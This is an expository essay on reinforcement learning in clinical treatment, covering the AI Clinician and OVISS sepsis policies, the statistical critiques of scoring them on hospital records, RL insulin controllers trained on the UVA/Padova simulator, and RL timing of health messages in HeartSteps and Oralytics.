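A reinforcement learning algorithm that explored during treatment would sometimes withhold a vasopressor from a patient whose blood pressure was collapsing, to learn the effect. In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) call such trial and error on real patients "patently unethical". Any harm would fall on the patient, who is often too ill to consent.

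Doctors experiment on patients in clinical trials, but they may assign treatments at random only when current evidence leaves experts uncertain which is better, a condition ethicists call equipoise. Under the protocol for the ARISE FLUIDS trial, *Australasian Resuscitation In Sepsis Evaluation*, for example, one group receives restricted fluids and an early vasopressor, while the other receives more fluid first and a vasopressor later if necessary. In the early-vasopressor group, the treating team still chooses the drug and the target pressure, and can give extra fluid to a patient who needs it.

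A randomised trial is a very narrow form of exploration. If a doctor chooses among 25 combinations of doses every four hours for three days, there are 25¹⁸ possible sequences, or about 10²⁵. A trial usually compares two of these sequences, or two simple rules for choosing doses. Hospital records contain thousands of different sequences, and learning from them puts no patient at further risk. Researchers working on insulin can also train their algorithms on simulated patients, but the effect of a treatment on one person with sepsis is much harder to model.

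### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt is *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), in which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented a policy learned from 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital. They divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour steps and described each step by 48 variables, including age, heart rate and laboratory results. They then clustered steps with similar readings into 750 groups, which served as the states. The actions were the 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. The lowest level of each was none, and the other four were quarters of the range of doses that doctors had given.

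The team then counted how often each action in each state led to each of the other states. For example, if 40 patients in state 517 received action 8 and ten of them moved to state 230, that move would have a probability of 25% in the model. They left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, so the policy could choose only treatments that doctors had used reasonably often. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

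To find a policy, the team used policy iteration, which starts from a random policy and calculates the value of every state under it:

V(s) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) · [R(s′) + γV(s′)]

Here a is the action the policy takes in state s, T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ follows, R(s′) is the reward for reaching s′, and γ is the discount factor, set to 0.99. The program then changes the action in each state to the one with the highest value, recalculates the values, and repeats until nothing changes. The table of probabilities acts as a crude simulator of intensive care, and the final policy is the best one for that simulator.

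The team built 500 such models from different clusterings, chose the one with the best cautious estimate on held-out Boston records, and tested it on 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals. The second database did not record survival at 90 days, so the test used deaths in hospital instead. On the scale from −100 to +100, the learned policy scored 84.5 and the doctors 56.9. Without discounting, a score of 84.5 would mean that about 8% of patients died, and with discounting even fewer, whereas 16% of these patients actually died in hospital. Such a gain would be extraordinary, since according to the paper, every attempt over the previous 10 to 15 years to develop new treatments that reduce deaths from sepsis had failed.

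The policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. In the second database, patients received vasopressors 17% of the time, compared with the 30% they would have received under the policy. The paper also reported that death rates were lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommended ones, and rose the further doses were above or below them.

### Scoring a policy that nobody followed

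The score of 84.5 comes from a method called importance weighting, which gives more weight to patients who received the treatment the new policy would have chosen. Suppose doctors give a vasopressor to 20% of patients in a certain state, and a new policy would give it to all of them. Out of 100 such patients, the 20 who received the drug each get a weight of 1/0.2, or 5, so together they represent all 100. The other 80 get a weight of zero. If 15 of the 20 survived, the estimated survival rate under the new policy is 75%.

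With a second decision of the same kind, only four of the 100 patients can be expected to have received the drug both times. Each has a weight of 25, so one more or one fewer death changes the estimated survival rate by 25 percentage points. After a third decision, the expected number of matching patients is 0.8, so there may be none.

In general, a patient's weight is the product of one ratio for each decision,

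w = Π π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_doctors(aₜ | sₜ)

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability of choosing the treatment that the patient actually received at step t. In the weighted version of the method, which the AI Clinician team used, the estimate is ΣwR/Σw, where R is each patient's return.

Real policies agree with doctors more often than in this example, but few patients match a policy throughout a long stay. If doctors choose the policy's action 80% of the time, only about 5% of patients will match it through 13 decisions. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) counted the matching patients in sepsis records, using 750 states and 25 actions, as in the AI Clinician. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had received the recommended treatment at every step. Their stays were also unusually short, averaging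 3.7 steps compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

The effective sample size is the number of patients who meaningfully contribute to such an estimate. A common formula for it, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each patient's weight, accounts for unequal weights. If nine patients have a weight of 1 and a tenth has a weight of 91, the effective sample size is only 1.2, because the tenth patient's outcome almost entirely determines the estimate.

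The AI Clinician team avoided weights of exactly zero by assuming, for the evaluation, that the policy took its recommended action 99% of the time and one of the 24 other actions 1% of the time. Every patient then counts, but those whose treatment differed from the recommended treatment count very little. If the 1% is spread evenly over the other actions, a single departure divides a patient's weight by about 2,400, other things being equal.

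Lee, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*, describe a policy that chose the dose of the sedative dexmedetomidine every six hours. They evaluated the policy with both importance weighting and fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a model to predict the rewards the policy would earn.

| Records | Method | Learned policy | Doctors | Effective sample |
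|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,531 admissions, first hospital | Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.390 | −0.051 | Not applicable |
| 2,531 admissions, first hospital | Importance weighting | −0.475 (−3.197 to 1.222) | 0.283 | 3.33 |
| 274 admissions, second hospital | Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.186 | −0.436 | Not applicable |
| 274 admissions, second hospital | Importance weighting | 0.923 (0.005 to 2.667) | −0.251 | 8.00 |

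At the first hospital, fitted Q-evaluation and importance weighting give opposite results on whether the policy or the doctors did better. The paper's abstract reports only the fitted Q-evaluation results, which favour the policy at both hospitals. Their error margins are narrow but don't account for possible errors in the prediction model for doses that doctors rarely gave. Importance weighting can't show which result is right, because its effective sample is about three admissions.

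### Objections to the AI Clinician

Importance weighting can also give a high score to a policy that no doctor would accept. In most of the 500 models in the 2018 paper, giving no one fluids or vasopressors scored higher than the doctors' actual treatment. Jeter and colleagues took this as a sign of a problem with the model or its evaluation. Gottesman and colleagues had seen the same result with one of their estimators and explained that only patients who received neither treatment match a no-treatment policy, and doctors had left those patients untreated because they were less ill.

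In Gottesman and colleagues' experiment, a standard RL algorithm tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died anyway. The records included almost no equally ill patients who went untreated, so the algorithm had no evidence against withholding treatment and rated it above treatments with known poor results.

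Jeter and colleagues argue that the evaluation would fail to catch such a mistake. If a policy departs from the doctors' choices whenever a patient is very ill, those patients get almost no weight, so their deaths lower the doctors' score but barely affect the policy's. When they built their own version of the AI Clinician using data from 5,366 patients, it had a high estimated score but recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

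They also objected to the four-hour steps. Within one step, a patient's blood pressure can collapse, a doctor can start a vasopressor, and the pressure can recover. The data for that step may then show a normal average pressure and a vasopressor, and a learner could infer that patients with normal pressure should receive the drug.

A more basic difficulty is that the records omit some of the reasons for doctors' decisions. A learner could get little from the logs of Google's cooling plants because the settings hardly varied. Sepsis treatment varies a great deal, but it depends on how ill the patient is, and sicker patients are more likely to die whatever treatment they receive. Statisticians call this confounding, and a learner can correct for it only if the data include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

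In *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022) describe policies that consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death. Doctors gave these patients vasopressors only about 40% of the time, and much less in the last ten hours. Some families had decided, after talking to the doctors, to stop extraordinary measures, and the data did not record those decisions, so the difference does not necessarily mean that the doctors gave up too early. The AI Clinician team tried to remove such patients by excluding anyone who died soon after coming off vasopressors, but the timing of a death is only indirect evidence of what doctors and families had decided.

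Confounding also undermines the link between survival and agreement with the recommended doses. Gottesman and colleagues plotted death rates against the gap between actual and recommended doses and got the same U-shaped curve as in the AI Clinician paper, with the lowest death rate where the gap was zero. A policy that chose treatments at random and one that never treated anybody produced similar curves, and for vasopressors all three curves were indistinguishable. Most of the recommended doses were close to zero compared with the largest doses in the records, so a large gap usually meant that the patient had received a very large dose, and such patients are usually very ill.

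A patient's recommended dose could also depend mostly on an arbitrary step in preparing the data. Gottesman and colleagues repeatedly grouped the same patients into 100 states, starting the clustering from different random points. The resulting policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices, and on only 14% when they used 200 states.

### The developers' reply

In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied that the system was a proof of concept and "nowhere near ready as a medical device". They agreed that the no-drug policy's score was meaningless because it reflected only the healthiest patients, but denied that the same bias explained the AI Clinician's score. They argued that a policy that had learned to favour healthy, untreated patients would have recommended few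 drugs, whereas theirs recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave.

They also rejected the replication. Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and included only patients who received both treatments, which left out the important decision of whether to start treatment. The patient with untreated low blood pressure was a single case, and the real doctors had also let that patient's pressure stay at about 50 for more than ten hours with little change in the vasopressor dose. It is also not clear that 65 is the right target for everybody. Earlier trials had found no difference in deaths between pressure targets, and in some trials improving short-term measurements led to worse survival.

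The team reported that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. This gives some reassurance about rare treatments, but in the other 237 states, almost a third, the policy recommended something doctors did at most 5% of the time. The team also showed that simulated patients treated in the doctors' way died at almost exactly the real rate, 22.47% against 22.5%. This confirms that the model can reproduce the results of what doctors did, but it is much weaker evidence of what would happen under different treatment.

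The reply convincingly answers the narrow charge that the AI Clinician learned to withhold drugs, but it does not establish that the score of 84.5 is right, because the score still depends on the few patients whose treatment closely matched the policy throughout. The two sides were also closer than the exchange suggests. Three of the AI Clinician's developers co-wrote both Gottesman and colleagues' 2018 critique and the short set of recommendations that followed, *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019). The guidelines conclude that RL from patient records will be most reliable for refining existing practice, because a policy close to what doctors already do matches the treatment of more patients.

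### OVISS: when to add vasopressin

The later OVISS study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), used RL to learn a rule for when to start vasopressin, a much narrower decision. Noradrenaline is the standard first vasopressor in septic shock, and doctors may add vasopressin if blood pressure stays too low, but nobody knows exactly when they should. Every hour for up to 120 hours, the rule either recommends starting vasopressin or does not.

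The study covered 14,453 patients. The team trained the rule on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals. They tested it on 628 other patients from the same hospitals and 10,217 from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States. According to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a critical appraisal by doctors, the reward was 1 point for each hour of survival, 1 to 3 points for improvements such as better organ function or a lower noradrenaline dose, and −20 for death.

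In the outside hospitals, the learned rule and the doctors behaved very differently:

| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median noradrenaline dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median time since shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |

When care in a given hour matched the rule, the adjusted odds of death in hospital were 19% lower (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). The odds of needing kidney replacement therapy were also lower, but the odds of needing a ventilator were unchanged. Three simple rules, such as starting vasopressin above a fixed noradrenaline dose, did worse than the doctors.

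OVISS has advantages over the AI Clinician because it makes one decision instead of choosing among 25 combinations, works in hourly steps, and was tested on data from many hospitals. But the result is still an association between matching the rule and surviving, because doctors chose who received vasopressin and when. The researchers adjusted for recorded differences between patients, but the data lacked the source of the infection and how soon doctors dealt with it, for instance by draining an abscess. Doctors who find the source quickly may also start vasopressin promptly, and their patients would do better even if vasopressin had no effect.

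Kalimouttou and colleagues estimated how strong such a hidden factor would have to be. Their measure, the E-value, is

E = x + √(x(x − 1))

With x = 1/√0.81, or about 1.11, E is 1.46. A hidden factor linked to both matching the rule and surviving, each by a risk ratio of 1.46, could explain the whole result. For the upper end of the confidence interval, 0.91, the same formula gives about 1.27, so a weaker factor could make the result statistically insignificant. Hidden differences of that size are plausible in patients this ill.

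The team also tested for associations that should not exist, such as a link between following the rule and dying in an odd- rather than even-numbered hour, and found none, which makes a gross statistical error less likely. However, the result was sensitive to apparently minor choices. It was no longer statistically significant with two-hour steps or with equal weights for the parts of the reward. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 changed the odds ratio to 0.91, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.11.

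The 87% figure is also suspect because OVISS's rule can recommend only vasopressin, so some of its recommendations may identify patients who need more care of any kind. Gottesman and colleagues found a similar problem in a learner whose only possible action was to put a patient on a ventilator. It did so far more often than doctors, because it had no other way to treat patients who needed help. The overuse disappeared when they let it choose fluids and vasopressors as well. The Bottom Line also notes that OVISS's learning method did not penalise actions that doctors had never taken in a given situation.

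*Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock*, a systematic review, found that studies of patient records disagreed about whether starting vasopressors early saves lives, and attributed this mainly to confounding by severity and inconsistent definitions. Two large randomised trials found no improvement in survival. Those trials concerned the first vasopressor and used one strategy for all patients, so they do not refute OVISS or the AI Clinician, whose recommendations depend on the patient. The review also suggests that a particular group of patients may benefit from early vasopressors. But the results weaken any general case for the AI Clinician's tendency to recommend less fluid and more vasopressor.

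### Tests on current patients

Researchers have moved the AI Clinician towards bedside use in stages. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a test in "shadow mode" at two British NHS trusts. The software makes recommendations from patients' current records, but the doctors on duty do not see them, so a bad recommendation cannot hurt anyone. Researchers can then compare the recommendations with what the doctors did. The next stage, according to Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, was to run the software in real time at the bedside in four intensive care units.

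That study planned to include only 64 participants and did not randomise them, so it could test whether the software worked and whether doctors accepted it, but not whether it saved lives. Its registry entry, *AI Clinician XP2*, was last updated in February 2023, gives June 2023 as the expected finish and lists the study's status as "unknown". As of late 2026, there appear to be no published results from a randomised trial of either the AI Clinician or the OVISS rule. New work still relies on old records. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, August 2026) reports a policy for steroid doses trained and tested on two existing databases.

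The randomised VASSPR trial, described in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock*, addresses the question behind OVISS. It randomly assigns whole hospitals to one of two guidelines and switches them between the two over time. Doctors following one guideline consider vasopressin once the noradrenaline dose reaches 0.1 µg/kg/min, while those following the other wait until 0.4. The main outcome is death within 28 days. OVISS's rule typically started vasopressin at 0.20 and doctors at 0.37, so fewer deaths with the lower threshold would support the direction of its advice. The trial does not test the learned rule's hourly decisions, but it avoids the problem of hidden reasons because chance decides which guideline a hospital uses.

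### What doctors do with the advice

A policy of this kind would advise a doctor, who could reject the advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) tested how much such advice affects what doctors prescribe. In the study, 86 intensive care doctors prescribed fluids and vasopressors for patients described on a screen. Some cases came with no advice, while others showed the doses chosen by other doctors, the AI Clinician's dose, or the AI Clinician's dose with a list of the readings that had influenced it most.

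The AI advice shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 millilitres an hour. Adding the explanation made no real difference, and doctors' opinions of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations influenced their prescriptions. The doctors changed their doses even though they rated their likelihood of using such a system at only 2.2 to 2.6 out of 5 on average. Advice to give more than usual made prescriptions vary more between doctors, although the tool is meant to make treatment more consistent.

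This influence is dangerous if the advice is wrong. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of skin diagnosis in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners rejected bad advice from an AI system. The fallback in this field is the doctor's right to refuse the AI's advice, and it may fail more often than the automatic fallbacks that protect a cooling plant.

Doctors may also follow only part of the advice. Sivaraman and colleagues asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while treating recorded cases with help from the AI Clinician. Some ignored it throughout, and some accepted at least part of every recommendation. Others accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole. A fourth group adjusted the recommendations, for example by following the advice on one drug while changing or delaying the other.

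A patient treated in this way receives a mixture of the doctor's usual care and the learned policy, or a compromise between them. The scores calculated from old records do not apply to such treatment. A trial would therefore need to compare the number of deaths among patients whose doctors have the advice with the number among patients whose doctors do not.

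## Dosing insulin

Insulin dosing in type 1 diabetes is medicine's strongest case for training in a simulator. Researchers can model how the body handles glucose much better than they can model sepsis, and they have used these models to build virtual patients. In 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted these virtual patients in place of animals for testing automatic insulin controllers.

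### Why insulin is hard to dose

Insulin is a hormone that moves glucose from the blood into the tissues and makes the liver release less of it. People with type 1 diabetes cannot produce insulin, so they inject it or wear a pump. Too little insulin lets blood glucose rise, which damages the body over years. Too much can severely deprive the brain of glucose, which it needs constantly, and lead to coma and death within hours. The usual target range for blood glucose is 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), or 3.9 to 10 millimoles per litre.

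Insulin also acts late. A pump delivers it under the skin, and it takes time to reach the blood and more time to affect the liver and other tissues. The glucose sensor sits under the skin too, so its readings lag behind blood glucose. By the time a controller detects the rise after a meal, it should already have given the insulin. If it gives a large dose to catch up, much of that dose may act after the body has absorbed the meal. A pump that contains only insulin cannot reverse an overdose, so the wearer has to eat sugar.

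*In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) simulated a malfunctioning pump emptying itself at its full speed of 150 units an hour. In a virtual patient very sensitive to insulin, glucose fell from 110 to 90 mg/dL in 27.5 minutes and reached 70 by 37.5 minutes. By then, the pump had delivered about 94 units, twice what the average virtual adult uses in a day, and much of that insulin had yet to act.

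An "artificial pancreas" connects the sensor and pump through a control algorithm. In the hybrid systems common today, the algorithm adjusts the background supply of insulin, but the wearer must tell the system about each meal and estimate its carbohydrates.

### The UVA/Padova simulator

Researchers at the universities of Virginia and Padova built the simulator from equations that track glucose and insulin through the stomach, gut, blood, liver and other tissues. The equation for glucose in the blood is

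dGₚ/dt = EGP + Ra − Uᵢᵢ − E − k₁Gₚ + k₂Gₜ

Gₚ is the amount of glucose in the blood plasma and Gₜ the amount in the tissues. The liver adds glucose at the rate EGP and the gut at the rate Ra. The brain and red blood cells use it at a constant rate Uᵢᵢ, and the kidneys remove it at the rate E when the level is high. The last two terms describe the exchange between blood and tissues.

Insulin lowers EGP and makes the tissues use more glucose. Its effect on the tissues, X, follows the insulin level in the blood with a delay:

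dX/dt = p(I − I_b − X)

where I is the insulin level, I_b its baseline and p a rate that differs between patients. If p is 0.03 per minute, for example, X takes 23 minutes to cover half the distance to its new value after a sudden rise in insulin.

Each virtual patient is a set of values for the model's 26 free parameters. The 2008 version had 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children, and models of three commercial glucose sensors and two pumps. According to *Diabetes Technology*, the simulator runs a day of automatic control in under two seconds, or a year in about 12 minutes.

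The developers created the 300 virtual patients from estimates of how the model's parameters vary between people, rather than by copying 300 real people. According to *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014), in 2008 they had reliable data on this variation only for adults without diabetes. They assumed that the parameters vary as much among people with type 1 diabetes, and changed some of the averages. To create children and adolescents, they adjusted the averages again, for instance making children more sensitive to insulin. They then checked the results against clinical data, including glucose readings from children with type 1 diabetes.

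### What the FDA accepted

In January 2008, the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials in preclinical tests of insulin controllers. In April, it allowed a human trial of a controller that the developers had tested only in simulation. That controller used model-predictive control, not RL.

The simulator replaced the animal trials but not the human ones. Kovatchev and colleagues stressed that simulation is a prerequisite for clinical trials, and that good results in simulation do not guarantee good results in people. They also said it was premature to call the simulator FDA-approved, because the agency had only accepted it for certain preclinical experiments. This distinction is often lost in later papers; for example, *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (2026) calls it "approved".

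The FDA's acceptance was also narrower than many later uses of the simulator. As of 2014, it covered only single-meal scenarios, according to Dalla Man and colleagues. Users could simulate several meals, but the results would not be realistic because the virtual patients' parameters never changed. The FDA has since also accepted the simulator for preclinical tests of some new insulins and glucose sensors, according to *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec*.

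A simulator needs to be more accurate for training a policy than for testing it, because an RL algorithm tries millions of doses and may learn to exploit small errors in the equations.

### An RL controller for 30 virtual patients

*An Insulin Bolus Advisor for Type 1 Diabetes Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls trial-and-error learning impractical in real clinical settings and recommends the simulator instead. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (2020), Fox, Lee and colleagues used an open-source version of the simulator with 30 virtual patients and trained a separate policy for each.

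Every five minutes, the policy chose an insulin dose based on the last four hours of sensor readings and doses. It needed the past doses because insulin takes time to act, so a patient with a glucose level of 180 needs more insulin if the last dose was hours ago than if they have just taken a large one. *An Improved Strategy for Blood Glucose Control Using Multi-Step Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Gu, 2024) instead accounts for this delay with a formula for how the drug's concentration decays.

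Fox and colleagues capped each dose at roughly a normal mealtime dose for that patient. They also made half of the policy's output range mean "no insulin", so a policy choosing at random would often give none. Without this second measure, catastrophic failures (glucose falling below 5 mg/dL, from which recovery is very unlikely) rose from 0% to 6.6% of test runs in one virtual child.

The reward was the negative of a standard risk score,

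risk(b) = 10 · [3.35506 · ((ln b)^0.8353 − 3.7932)]²

where b is blood glucose in mg/dL. (The paper prints the formula with a bracket missing.) The score is near zero at 139, equal at 70 and 280, and more than three times as high at 40 as at 70. It therefore treats low glucose as much more urgent than high glucose.

This reward had the same flaw as the first reward for the CIRCLES cars, since a policy could limit its total penalty by driving the patient's glucose to a deadly level, which ended the run. Fox and colleagues added a penalty of 100,000 for ending a run this way. On six of the virtual patients, the added penalty cut catastrophic failures from 4.2% of runs to 0.2%.

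The study compared RL with PID control tuned separately for each patient, and with a standard dosing formula that imitates a careful person who counts carbohydrates. Each method ran for 90,000 simulated days, in ten-day runs.

| Controller | Told about meals? | Median risk | Median time below 70 | Median time above 180 | Runs with catastrophic failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | No | 8.86 | 1.98% | 24.7% | 0.12% |
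| RL | No | 6.50 | 0.73% | 26.2% | 0.07% |
| Standard formula | Yes | 8.34 | 2.60% | 23.9% | 0.26% |
| PID with mealtime doses | Yes | 8.31 | 3.23% | 18.7% | 0.00% |
| RL with mealtime doses | Yes | 4.24 | 0.00% | 22.4% | 0.00% |

The paper's abstract reports that median risk fell from 8.34 with the standard formula to 4.24 with RL when both received meal announcements. Without announcements, RL's improvement over PID was about half as large, at 27%. It came from reducing low glucose, while time above the target range rose slightly. After unannounced meals, RL gave most of the extra insulin within an hour, whereas PID took over 90 minutes.

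The abstract also reports that total time with low glucose fell from 4,610 days to 6. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's results, which show that glucose was low at least 0.9% of the time in a quarter of the runs with the best RL controller. Those runs alone would add up to about 200 days. RL still did much better than the formula, but the reduction was probably smaller than the stated 99.8%.

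### The simulated harm of training

Each policy trained on 16.5 years of simulated experience, or about 1.7 million decisions. That comes to about 500 years for all 30 patients, and the team repeated the training three times.

Much of this experience would have killed a real patient. In the first 1,000 days of training, even the best policy found so far failed catastrophically in over 17% of ten-day test runs. At that rate, each patient would suffer at least 17 catastrophic failures in those 1,000 days. Most real people would eat sugar when their glucose fell, but the virtual patients never did, so this count overstates the number of deaths.

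More training did not make the policies reliably safe. Their performance kept fluctuating, and nearly half the test runs failed catastrophically when the team used the last version. When they chose the version with the lowest risk in a ten-day trial, nearly a fifth still failed. The rate fell to 0.07% only when they also rejected every version that let glucose drop below 30 mg/dL in the trial.

To reduce training, Fox and colleagues took a policy trained on one patient and adapted it to another in the same age group. Without adaptation, the policy did better than PID's median in about 40% of runs and never failed catastrophically. After 100 days of adaptation, 0.5% of runs failed, and the rate was still 0.22% at the end. A pump that learns from its wearer could therefore start out safe and become dangerous for a while.

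Such failures are easy to miss. The adapted policies failed 20 times in 90,000 days of testing, or about once every 4,500 days. There were no failures in a smaller test that covered more than 12 simulated years.

### What the virtual patients leave out

Fox and colleagues did include some real-life difficulties by varying the time and size of meals and adding errors to the sensor readings. Median risk was 6.50 when the policy had to detect meals itself and 4.24 when the patient received mealtime doses. A policy given the patient's exact internal state, including food in the stomach, scored 3.58. On seven difficult patients, policies trained repeatedly on the same sequence of meals and sensor errors failed catastrophically in 2.05% of runs, compared with 0.15% for policies trained on varied sequences.

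The simulator also does not model physical activity, according to *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients*, although exercise can lower glucose sharply. Another simulator, described in *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*, includes exercise.

In the 2008 and 2013 versions, a virtual patient also never changed. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* (2026) points out that the same meal had the same effect at breakfast and dinner, whereas a real person's sensitivity to insulin varies during the day. These versions also could not simulate an infection that makes insulin less effective for a week. In *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (2018), Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues made the virtual patient change within a day, which extended the simulator's valid range from a single meal to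 a single day. The policies of Fox and colleagues trained for years in a version based on the 2008 model. Fox and colleagues did not test them with exercise, illness or changes in insulin sensitivity, so their results give no estimate of how much performance would fall under those conditions.

The 2008 model also underestimated low glucose, partly because it left out the way insulin's effect grows as glucose falls. The developers corrected this in 2013. The fault affects Fox and colleagues' main result. The amounts of low glucose in the table are probably too small, but RL's advantage over PID may remain in the corrected model because both were tested in the same simulator.

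### RL-DITR: a simulator learned from hospital records

In type 2 diabetes, the body still makes insulin but responds poorly to it, and some patients eventually need injections. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, built RL-DITR, a system that recommends doses for such patients in hospital. Its policy trained on the predictions of a neural network, the "patient model", instead of equations of the body. The network learned from the records of 12,981 patients in Shanghai to predict how glucose would respond to treatment.

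The patient model was wrong by an average of 38 mg/dL on patients from the same hospital. With an error of that size, a patient predicted to be at 80 could actually be at a harmless 118 or a dangerous 42. Perhaps for this reason, the team also trained the policy to imitate doctors' doses, which kept its recommendations within a reasonable range. Its doses differed from the doctors' by only 1.1 units on average, but this agreement does not show that patients would do better. Patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones did have better glucose control, but such a pattern can be misleading, as it was in the sepsis records.

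On 40 past cases, RL-DITR's doses differed from the reference doses set by a panel of experts by 1.18 units on average. Junior doctors' doses differed by 1.46 units and senior doctors' by 0.95.

The team then tried the system on 16 hospital patients for five days. Doctors reviewed each recommendation and accepted 90%. Average glucose fell from 200 mg/dL on the first day to 155 on the last, and time in the target range rose from 61% to 86%. Time below the range stayed at just over 1%, and there were no severe lows.

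The trial had no control group, and its patients were in hospital specifically to bring their glucose under control. In a similar study, *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested iNCDSS, a system that does not use RL, on 23 hospital patients. Average glucose fell even further, from 204 to 142 mg/dL, over about a week. This suggests that little of the improvement in the RL trial may be due to RL.

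### A randomised trial of a different system

A larger trial followed, run by some of the same researchers, but it tested a different system from RL-DITR. In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 149 patients at three Chinese hospitals to insulin doses recommended by an AI system or chosen by senior doctors. Over five days, glucose was in the target range 76.4% of the time with the AI system and 73.6% with the doctors. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −2.7 to 8.0 percentage points. The AI system met the trial's standard for being no worse than the doctors, which allowed a deficit of up to 6 points, but the trial did not show that it was better.

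The system in this trial was iNCDSS, which uses XGBoost to mimic the dosing of senior doctors, according to the trial's *Study protocol*. XGBoost is a supervised learning method that combines many decision trees. Doctors accepted 98.9% of iNCDSS's recommendations and no patient had severe low blood sugar, which shows that software can safely copy expert dosing under supervision. The trial does not test RL's main potential advantage, which is finding better doses than the experts use. As of late 2026, there appears to be no published randomised trial of RL-DITR.

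### RL in insulin pumps

There is no clear evidence that any approved insulin pump uses RL. In 2020, Fox and colleagues described PID as the most common basis for recent commercial systems, such as Medtronic's hybrid system. Manufacturers may have changed their methods since, but a product's "AI" label is weak evidence of which method it uses. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (2026), a review of randomised trials, found the term applied to products ranging from software that advises doctors to neural networks in automated pumps. The January 2026 RL controller with a safety limiter had been run only on ten virtual adults and ten virtual children.

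Human trials of an RL pump would also have to be large or long to detect rare failures. The trial by Ying and colleagues covered about 745 patient-days. If a pump's policy caused one catastrophic failure every 4,500 days, as the adapted policies did in simulation, a trial of that size would have an 85% chance of recording none.

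## Timing health messages on a phone

Researchers have let RL algorithms learn live on people when timing health messages, because a badly timed suggestion to take a walk usually causes only brief annoyance, whereas an insulin pump that experiments can kill its wearer. Several times a day, the algorithm decides whether to send a message. A sensor records what the person does next, and the algorithm updates its policy while the trial is running.

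### HeartSteps and Oralytics

HeartSteps is an app that encourages walking, and researchers have tested versions of it since 2015. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes the algorithm in the second version. Oralytics encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth well. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the Oralytics algorithm.

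| | HeartSteps, version 2 | Oralytics |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Five a day, about 2.5 hours apart | Two a day, an hour before the usual brushing times |
| Main inputs | Location, temperature, recent activity, recent messages | Time of day, recent brushing, recent prompts, whether the person opened the app the day before |
| Reward | Logarithm of the steps taken in the next 30 minutes | Brushing quality, minus a cost for overusing prompts |
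| Learning | Every night, separately for each person | Every Sunday, from everyone's data together |

A reward that counted only the next half hour would encourage the algorithm to send too many messages. In data from the first HeartSteps trial, people who had recently received many suggestions responded less to the next one. The second version therefore keeps track of a "dosage",

X[t+1] = 0.95·X[t] + (1 if the app has sent any suggestion since the last decision, otherwise 0)

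With five decisions a day, a message's contribution to the dosage halves in just under three days. The algorithm uses the dosage to estimate how much a message sent now would reduce later walking, and weighs this against the immediate benefit.

### Thompson sampling

Both apps use a form of Thompson sampling to choose when to send messages. The algorithm starts with a range of plausible values for the effect of a message. It draws one value at random, acts as if that value were true, and then updates the range based on the result.

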